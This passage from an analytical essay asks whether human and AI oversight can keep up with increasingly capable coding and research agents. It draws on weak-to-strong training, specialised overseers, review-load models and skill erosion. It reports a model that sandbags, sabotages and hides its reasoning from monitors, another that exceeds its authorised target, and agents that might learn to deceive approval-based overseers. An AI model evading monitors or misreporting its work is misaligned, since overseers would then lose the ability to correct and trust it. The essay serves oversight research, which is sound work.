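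*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes this approach for software in general. Once agents produce more work than people can review, or work that people can't judge, people would approve the decisions and contracts that changes must respect. A contract here is an agreement between parts of a system, such as which team owns a piece of data and what unit it is stored in. Decisions and contracts are short, rarely revised and far fewer than the changes to the software.

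These records go out of date, and agents that rely on them can then build the wrong thing. Gholinejad models the number of changes that rest on an outdated record and escape review as

r[1 − (1 − s)ᵏ](1 − ρd)

where r is the number of changes, k is the number of records each change relies on, s is the chance that a record is outdated, ρ is the share of changes that someone reviews, and d is the chance that a review catches the problem. An outdated record isn't necessarily wrong, so the formula gives an upper limit on the number of wrong changes that get through for this reason.

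The table applies Gholinejad's illustrative values to 1,000 changes a week, of which people can review 40. Each change relies on five records, and a human review catches 80% of the problems.

| Safeguard | Chance that a record is outdated | Changes that escape each week |
|---|---|---|
| People review 40 changes | 5% | 219 |
| People review 40 changes and keep records more current | 1% | 47 |
| A program checks every change and catches 90% | 5% | 23 |

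If the agents doubled their output and people still reviewed only 40 changes, the first figure would rise to 445. The last row assumes that the outdated records are already marked as such. Otherwise, a change that agrees with one will pass the check.

Gholinejad labels as opinion the claim that people should move to judging decisions and contracts, and reports no measured effect. There is some evidence that keeping written records up to date is difficult. Nearly half of 452 popular code repositories had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the median file that named locations in the repository, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations couldn't be found, depending on how one reads the references. The proposed checks also can't enforce decisions that nobody wrote down, and some rely on an agent to compare a change with the records, so they depend on how well the agent judges.

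### Learning from weaker labels

For many tasks, nobody can write a complete specification. People can instead label examples as good or bad and train a more capable model on the labels, hoping that it learns what they were trying to judge and doesn't copy their mistakes. This is weak-to-strong generalisation, the effect that made cheap labels useful in the experiments on label budgets. In easy-to-hard generalisation, people label only tasks they can judge well, and the model has to handle harder ones. Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model to grade solutions to easier mathematics problems and used it to choose between solutions to harder ones.

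Researchers measure weak-to-strong training by the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

recovered performance = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The supervisor's accuracy is the accuracy of the weak labels. The student is the stronger model trained on those labels, and the ceiling is that model's accuracy when trained on correct labels instead. If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 81% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 70% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative score.

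The method became widely known through a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They used small models to stand in for human supervisors and large models to stand in for a future AI. The large models consistently did better than the small models supervising them, but with ordinary training they still fell well short of their full ability. On language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model at about GPT-2's level came close to GPT-3.5's level when the training encouraged it to stay confident in its own answers. These models are now several generations old, and the small models' mistakes may not have resembled those human supervisors make.

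Consistent labelling mistakes do much more harm than random ones. A student can still learn the pattern if reviewers mislabel a fifth of the flawed routines at random, because the other four-fifths are labelled correctly. But if web engineers label every routine with uneven random numbers as secure, the student learns that uneven numbers are fine.

A good average can hide consistent errors on one kind of routine. Suppose a test contains 100 routines, and ten of them have the random-number flaw. The engineers judge none of those ten correctly and 72 of the other 90. A student trained on correct labels judges all ten and 88 of the others correctly. A student trained on the engineers' labels also judges 88 of the others correctly, but none of the ten.

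| | Routines with the random-number flaw | Other routines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 0 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 72% |
| Student trained on their labels | 0 of 10 | 88 of 90 | 88% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 10 of 10 | 88 of 90 | 98% |

The student has recovered 62% of the gap and is as blind to the signing flaw as its supervisors.

Theory supports this worry. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses three training strategies, including brief training on weak labels, and shows that, within its framework, none meets the goals of weak-to-strong generalisation. When both the model's earlier training data and the weak labels are biased, mixing them generally can't lead the model to the right answers. The paper proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties, but it is impractical.

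Changes in the type of task can also cause problems. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the student often did worse than its supervisors when the data differed from what the supervisors had learned from. This is worrying for easy-to-hard training, since hard tasks may differ from easy ones in more than difficulty. Their remedy learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors, and it beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data. It worked partly by giving more weight to the more accurate supervisors, so it would help less if all the supervisors had the same gap in their knowledge.

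Other researchers try to filter out the harmful labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method that learns when to trust the weak supervisor, and cites earlier evidence that confident but wrong labels can completely destabilise training when the data changes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines supervisors that have learned misleading patterns, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This can help only if the student's confidence is a better guide than the supervisor's labels, and it may not be if the supervisor has consistently misled the student.

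People therefore still have to know where their labels are systematically wrong. They can't learn this from recovered performance on the tasks that matter most, because calculating recovered performance requires correct labels. They can test the method on work that an expert can judge, but then they have to assume that the supervisors will make similar mistakes on work that no expert can judge.

### Narrow overseers whose findings are easy to check

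Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, argued in 2026 that AI overseers can become better than people at specific oversight tasks before AI is better than people at everything. He says general-purpose chatbots won't be superhuman overseers until general AI is superhuman, and that would be too late. A model may also be better at a task than at helping someone oversee it.

Steinhardt proposes training specialised assistants on large amounts of data. AI has improved fastest where data is plentiful, and AI systems generate plenty of transcripts, responses to prompts and records of their internal activity. Training also needs a way to score an assistant's answers. Steinhardt argues that this is possible for many oversight questions because their answers are hard to find but fairly easy to check. For example, it's hard to construct a situation in which a coding assistant puts malware into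 a user's code, but easy to confirm that it did.

One of his examples is behaviour elicitation, in which an assistant looks for prompts that make another model behave in a specified bad way, such as giving harmful advice. The assistant proposes prompts, the other model responds, and a judge model scores whether the response shows the behaviour. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant better at finding such prompts. Transluce used this method to find cases where models encouraged self-harm, became angry at users or reinforced delusions.

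His other example is feature description. A language model contains millions of artificial neurons, and researchers want to know which inputs activate each one. An assistant writes a description of a neuron, and a second model uses it to predict when the neuron will be active. The description's score depends on how well the predictions match the neuron's real activity. Transluce trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write these descriptions, and it did better than GPT-4, which was probably at least ten times larger. Researchers used the descriptions to investigate why many models answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8.

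This is good evidence that a small specialist can beat a large generalist at one oversight task. But describing a neuron is very different from judging whether an agent's code is secure. A neuron description can be checked against the neuron's measured activity, while the judge in behaviour elicitation is another language model that may be wrong. It's also much easier to confirm a bad behaviour that an assistant has found than to confirm that there are no others. People still have to specify which behaviours count. Steinhardt says this takes careful thought and is a large part of why Docent has tools for refining rubrics.

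One commenter asked how to train overseers when their findings are hard to verify, such as that an agent cheated in a way that fools expert coders or deliberately did poor work on safety research. Steinhardt replied that complicated properties like these hopefully reduce to simpler ones that people can verify, and that a capable enough assistant could understand how they fit together. This approach is unproven and, like decomposition, fails if the simpler checks leave something out. If neither the cryptographer nor the judge model detects a flaw, training will reward the assistant for missing it.

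The commenter also worried that if developers train the agent by rewarding it whenever the overseer approves, it could learn to deceive the overseer instead of behaving well. A more capable agent might manage this even if the overseer were better than any person at grading its work. Steinhardt hopes that a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch the deception. He also doubts that training models on approval should remain the main way to align them, and would rather find out which training data causes a behaviour and fix that data.

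An overseer can learn to satisfy its own judge in the same way. Another question in the discussion was whether Transluce's neuron descriptions just sounded good to a language model. Steinhardt answered that the score compares predictions based on the descriptions with the neurons' real activity, so fluent nonsense should score badly. But a language model makes those predictions, and he thinks the assistant has probably learned to write descriptions that suit that model. His team compared its descriptions with human ones and spot-checked them by hand, and the higher-scoring descriptions seemed better.

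Developers could instead use an overseer only for audits and never reward an agent for satisfying it. The agent would then have less chance to learn what the overseer misses. The commenter thought this would make the overseer less valuable, because developers couldn't use it directly to train out the behaviour it finds. They could still use its findings to repair the tasks that taught the agent to cheat, if they could identify those tasks.

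## Does a shortage of time become a shortage of competence as agents improve?

The security engineer can judge any web transcript if she has enough time, but this may change as agents improve. Agents may take on longer tasks, which take her longer to review. They may stop making the errors she finds easily but keep making the ones she misses. She may lose her skills because she no longer writes code herself. The transcripts may also reveal less about what the agents did and why. Any of these changes could make her look incompetent when she is just short of time, but only some would make her fail even with unlimited time.

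### Longer tasks take longer to review

In the detection model, an expert with a ceiling of 95% and a review time of half an hour finds 82% of flaws in an hour. If the agents' tasks grow until her review time is 50 hours, an hour's review finds only

0.95 × (1 − e^(−1/50)) ≈ 2%

A reviewer who can recognise only one flaw in 50 would do about as well.

| Time per transcript | Ceiling 95%, review time 5 hours | Ceiling 95%, review time 50 hours | Ceiling 2%, review time half an hour |
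|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 hours | 82% | 17% | 2% |
| 50 hours | 95% | 60% | 2% |

A company would have to pay for reviews that last ten hours or more to tell whether a reviewer is an expert who works slowly or someone whose limited skill extra time would not overcome.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate is imprecise because only five of METR's 228 tasks took people that long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

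According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon in METR's original data doubled every four months. At that rate, tasks become eight times as long in a year. If the expert's review time started at half an hour and grew at the same rate, an hour's review would find 21% of flaws after one year and 3% after two.

Review time may rise more slowly than task length, because a reviewer doesn't have to repeat the agent's work. There may also be fewer transcripts to review. If an agent does in one run what used to take eight, the engineer can spend eight times as long on that run's transcript. Longer tasks therefore put more pressure on her time only if the agents also do more work in total, or if long transcripts take more time to review for the same amount of work.

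The trend is also in dispute. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI progresses much more easily from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

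In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If Naam is right, the engineer has more time to adapt than the benchmark suggests.

### How fast the load grows

The total review load depends on how many items there are and how long each takes. Naito writes its yearly growth rate, g, as

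1 + g = (1 + g_V)(1 + g_L)

where g_V is the growth in the number of items and g_L is the growth in the time each item needs. If the number of transcripts doubles and each takes 50% longer to review, the load triples.

Naito has evidence that volume is growing but is unsure whether the review time per item is growing too, and includes the case where it isn't. The time per item could grow because reviewers increasingly can't tell where a statement came from. If they don't know whether a number is a measurement or a guess, they first have to work out how to judge it. Naito says nobody has measured the size of this effect.

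*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for one software company whose chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. In a little over a year, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If review time rises in proportion to length, the total review load grew about 5.4-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer grew about 3.6-fold. Counting pull requests alone would suggest it had only doubled. This estimate is rough, because a median isn't an average and a long change can be easy to review.

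Naito also calculates how long spare capacity lasts. If capacity starts at s times the load and grows at a yearly rate h, the load overtakes it after

ln(s) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)]

years. If the load grew 5.4-fold a year and capacity 1.5-fold, a company that started with twice the capacity it needed would run out in about half a year.

Naito developed this argument for institutions such as patent offices and courts, which can't control how much people submit. A company can tell its agents to produce less, so it chooses whether to let them produce more than its reviewers can check.

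Reviewers who fall behind in this way still lack only time, according to the unlimited-time test. But if a company never gives anyone 50 hours to review a transcript, it won't learn what its reviewers would have found, so it could lose the necessary competence without noticing.

### Which errors disappear first?

Better agents may lower a reviewer's detection ceiling even if her skill stays the same. Suppose a year's transcripts contain 80 simple slips and 20 subtle flaws. With unlimited time, the reviewer would find 95% of the slips and 20% of the subtle flaws. A new agent then makes 90% fewer slips and half as many subtle flaws.

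| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle flaws | 20 | 10 |
| Her detection ceiling | 80% | 53% |
| Flaws she would never find | 20 | 8.4 |

Her ceiling has dropped by 27 points, but the code can still be safer because the number of flaws too hard for her to catch has fallen by more than half. That benefit disappears if the company uses the new agent to produce three times as much work, because about 25 flaws would then be too hard for her to catch.

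A direct test of this idea would follow the same reviewers over several generations of agents and record which kinds of flaw remain and how many the reviewers find. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence. In that study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. They had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as if for a major conference.

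The agents completed all the engineering, with only one software bug needing a human fix. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The remaining errors were mostly errors of judgement. The agents gave up promising ideas after small tests, and one concluded from a few failures that an entire approach couldn't work. According to Newsroom America's report on METR's November update, models were also weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful.

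The first errors to disappear may therefore be those a computer can check, since developers can automatically train models to avoid them. These aren't necessarily the errors people find easiest to see. For instance, one of the original authors identified an agent's hasty conclusion as a kind of "proof by example" fallacy. Judging such work takes an expert a long time, but it isn't necessarily beyond the expert's competence. The backdoor experiments described earlier are consistent with this, since more capable models wrote more working backdoors, but not ones that were harder to detect.

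### What overseers lose when they stop doing the work

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. Bainbridge observed that a more capable automated system leaves its operator with less practice and less awareness of the situation, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails.

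A reviewer can lose context or skill, but only losing skill turns a shortage of time into a shortage of competence. An engineer who wrote the payment code herself knows which other functions depend on it. If an agent wrote it, she can find out by reading, so losing context makes her review take longer. But if she has forgotten why a certain pattern is dangerous, or never learned it, reading the code for longer may not help. Losing skill therefore lowers her detection ceiling, which is the most she can catch even with unlimited time.

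There are signs that developers are losing context. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." This is one person's account, and it doesn't show whether he could still judge the code if he looked.

The evidence on skill is mostly indirect. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average were not significantly faster. The experiments show that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, not that it erodes skills they already have, so the finding matters most for the next generation of reviewers.

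Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. This difference explains why overseeing agents may be harder, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure how much skill people lose.

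They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve work because it comes with a smooth summary. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it learns to produce smoother summaries, and the next reviewer has even less reason to look closely.

One way to preserve skill is to have people do some of the work themselves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much they would have to do. The change in a person's skill is

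φπh − γ(1 − h)

where π is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, h is the share people work on themselves, φ is how fast they learn and γ is how fast their skill erodes. To keep skill constant, they need to work on a share

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Suppose φ is ten times γ. If the AI gets 10% of cases wrong, people have to work on half of them. If it gets only 1% wrong, they have to work on 91%. Better AI makes it harder for people to maintain their skill, because they have fewer failures to learn from.

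This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the cases the AI gets wrong. A radiologist surely learns something from an ordinary scan too. *The Institutional Window* also analyses this possibility and finds that the required share still rises as the AI improves, unless checking a correct answer teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. But the rise can be small. If a correct case teaches half as much as a failure, the required share in the example goes from 15% to 17%, so a modest amount of regular practice might be enough.

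### Why staying alert becomes more expensive

Reviewers also need a reason to use their skill. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the cost of motivating people who check AI work. When the AI rarely fails, reviewers spend nearly all their effort confirming correct output, so a company has to pay them much more to keep checking carefully.

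*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if people's pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of getting them to make any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

Suppose a careful review takes effort that the engineer values at $50 and catches 80% of errors. The company pays her a bonus whenever the finished work is correct and can't fine her when it isn't. If the AI's error rate is p, a careful review raises her chance of earning the bonus by 0.8p.

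| AI's error rate | Bonus needed to make careful review worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | $625 |
| 1% | $6,250 |
| 0.1% | $62,500 |

The company would have to pay this bonus for nearly every transcript, because nearly every transcript is correct even if she does nothing.

The company could instead plant flaws in 5% of the transcripts and pay the reviewer for each one she finds. If she catches 80% of them, a reward of $1,250 makes careful review worthwhile for her and costs the company an average of $50 per transcript. This cost doesn't rise as the agents improve. The scheme works only if she can't tell planted flaws from natural ones and finding them takes the same kind of attention.

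Wharton also notes that oversight is cheaper when people can predict where the AI is likely to fail. Otherwise, a company might rationally accept occasional failures or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. These conclusions come from economic models, and professional reviewers may care about their work for reasons other than a bonus.

A reviewer who stops making an effort is still competent at first. In the detection model, she spends less time on each transcript than she has available. But if she goes long enough without reading carefully, she may lose her competence through lack of practice.

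### When transcripts show less

A transcript can include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. A monitor can use this to detect misconduct that the final output doesn't show. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that this is harder with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information.

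When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage that the internal monitors missed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's description of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It also stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so the results show what Astra can do but not how often it does so unprompted.

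Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on tasks it had to answer immediately. Astra had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes, with a full uncertainty range of 8 minutes to an hour. The same team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. A capable model could therefore make a substantial decision without explaining it in the transcript.

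Astra uses a design called a looped transformer. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors following its precedent and extending the technique until a model's reasoning was completely hidden from people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

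Less informative transcripts lower the detection ceiling even for the best expert. This is the shortage of information described earlier, not a lack of competence, and it affects some judgements more than others. The engineer can still find a vulnerability by reading the code the agent wrote, but she may no longer be able to tell whether the agent put it there on purpose.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. But the number of flags depends on how much misconduct the monitor catches as well as how often the model misbehaves. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80%, Sol would get 80 flags. Astra would get 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor was equally good, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only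 40%.

In a second test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond their authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. This result is harder to explain away because going beyond the target is an action, which is harder to hide than a thought. However, OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face break-in, so it covers a kind of misconduct the company already knew about.

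### The case that oversight can keep up

More capable agents could also make oversight easier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The paper lists ways automation could narrow the gap as well as widen it. The table sorts the main ones by what they affect.

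| What changes | How automation could narrow the gap | How automation could widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Agents do routine work, so researchers have more time for review | Agents produce more work, and companies employ fewer researchers |
| Competence | AI tools help people oversee the work | Results become harder to understand, and people lose hands-on knowledge |
| Information | Agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously | AI systems may hide misconduct |
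| Need for oversight | Agents make fewer errors | Agents make more errors, or each decision matters more |

Chan and colleagues compare AI tools to high-level programming languages. Most programmers can't read the machine code their programs compile to, yet they write more complex software than earlier programmers did, and it still behaves roughly as they intend. By this argument, losing a skill is harmless once people no longer need it. If the company's signing routines come with proofs that a computer can check, its engineers may no longer need to read every line.

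A compiler, which translates a program into machine code, does a precisely defined job, and Chan and colleagues note that its bugs are rare. An agent, however, often has to decide what a vague instruction means. People can rely on agents as they rely on compilers only where they can specify the result and check it.

Logs and monitoring are a stronger point in favour. A company can't reasonably record everything an employee types and thinks, but it can do this with an agent. Even if Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol, its transcripts may give the engineer more and better evidence than she ever had about her human colleagues.

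People may also keep their skills because they still do much of the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant rather than a replacement. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part, so this protection may not last.

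The time AI saves may not go into careful review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's AI code reviewer. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and dealt with about 14% more comments on each. More changes got human attention, which may be good for oversight, but maintainers had more work. Chan and colleagues also warn that researchers might use the hours they save to make AI more capable.

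### Experts who could still judge the work

The reviews in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues are encouraging for human oversight because the experts could judge days of work by the agents, some of it technically demanding. The original authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They explained what was wrong, including badly chosen data and conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments.

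AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. But they listed the most damaging problems alongside minor ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. The human experts knew which problems mattered most. This suggests that AI could find possible flaws and an expert could decide which are serious.

But the conditions favoured the experts. They had spent months on the same research questions, so they had the knowledge that Mitchell and colleagues fear overseers will lose. Each review took days. The experts also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The experiment covered only two research questions, although a run on one of them with a different model failed in similar ways.

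Most importantly, the papers were bad. An expert can reject a paper after finding one fatal error, but to accept one, she has to be satisfied that it has none. The experiment therefore shows that experts can recognise agents that are worse at research than they are, but not whether they would notice a subtle error in work that is otherwise better than their own.

### A company that doubled its output

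The study by He and colleagues is a larger test under ordinary working conditions. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

Human review became thinner as automated review expanded.

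| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment in the review | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if reviewers were missing many more errors. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, which supports the view that a company can produce much more code with less human review of each change.

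But these figures could miss a serious decline:

- A developer reverses a change only after someone notices a problem. The flawed signing routine works and passes its tests, so nobody would reverse it.
- The number of reversals per developer did rise, to 1.4 times its earlier level. Their share fell because the total number of pull requests rose faster.
- The study looked for follow-up fixes only within 7 or 14 days, and couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same file as the original change.
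- The company may have applied its AI label more often to safer changes.

The figures also don't cover security incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. Reversals are therefore good at revealing obvious failures, but a loss of competence would show up mainly in subtle ones.

The review records suggest that the company was short of reviewers' time rather than competence. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. When reviewers did look at AI-written changes, they commented slightly more than on other changes, so they could apparently still find things to say.

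The same explanation fits the drop in review comments that Bodkin and colleagues found in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the others. If the cause were that AI-written code had become too hard to understand, comments on the other pull requests shouldn't have fallen nearly as much. A general shortage of attention is a better explanation, although some of the code in those other pull requests was probably AI-written too.

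*On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI and found that 79% of the merged ones had no review or comment from anyone else. When nobody reads a change, there is no evidence about whether anyone could have judged it. Nobody gets practice at judging changes either, so a shortage of time could contribute to a later loss of skill.

### How to tell which change is happening

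A company could find out by repeating the diagnostic experiment every year and keeping some old transcripts in reserve. Its regular reviewers and specialists who still write code by hand would both judge old and new transcripts, with ample time for each. The table shows invented detection rates for four possible causes, starting from 93% in the first year.

| What has changed | Regular reviewers, old transcripts | Regular reviewers, new transcripts | Specialists, new transcripts |
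|---|---|---|---|
| Only the time needed | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Flaws have become subtler | 93% | 55% | 90% |
| Regular reviewers have lost skill | 60% | 60% | 93% |
| New transcripts contain less evidence | 93% | 55% | 55% |

If the new transcripts only take longer to judge, everyone still judges them well. If reviewers have lost skill, they also do worse on old transcripts that their team could once judge. If even the specialists miss flaws, the flaws may be too subtle or the transcripts may lack the evidence needed to find them. To find out which, the company could add evidence, such as a log the agent can't write to, and see whether detection improves.

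As in the original experiment, the planted flaws have to resemble natural ones. The company also has to keep some people in practice, or it will have no specialists to compare with.

Everyday records can give an earlier warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend less time per item while approving just as much, or spend no longer on complex work than on simple work. Either pattern would suggest that reviewers are paying less attention, but wouldn't show why. Such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it can keep a file open without reading it.

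When a company discovers a flaw late, it can go back to the person who approved the work. Chan and colleagues propose regular reviews of such flaws that record how serious each one was, how long it went unnoticed and how much human and automated review the work had received. The company could also give the original reviewer the same transcript again, with plenty of time and no hints. If she finds the flaw, she probably lacked time in the first review. If she doesn't, the company can show her the flaw to find out whether she lacked knowledge or evidence.

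Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly. In their comprehension audits, independent experts select a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice, without help from AI. If a quarter of projects would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

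A failed audit alone doesn't show whether the team lacked competence or just the time to read the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose giving the team a deadline to fix the gap in its understanding before a second check. If the team can explain the work after studying it for two weeks, it had mainly lacked time, but if it still can't, it probably needs someone with different expertise. No AI company has tried these audits yet, so it's unclear how reliably auditors could grade them.
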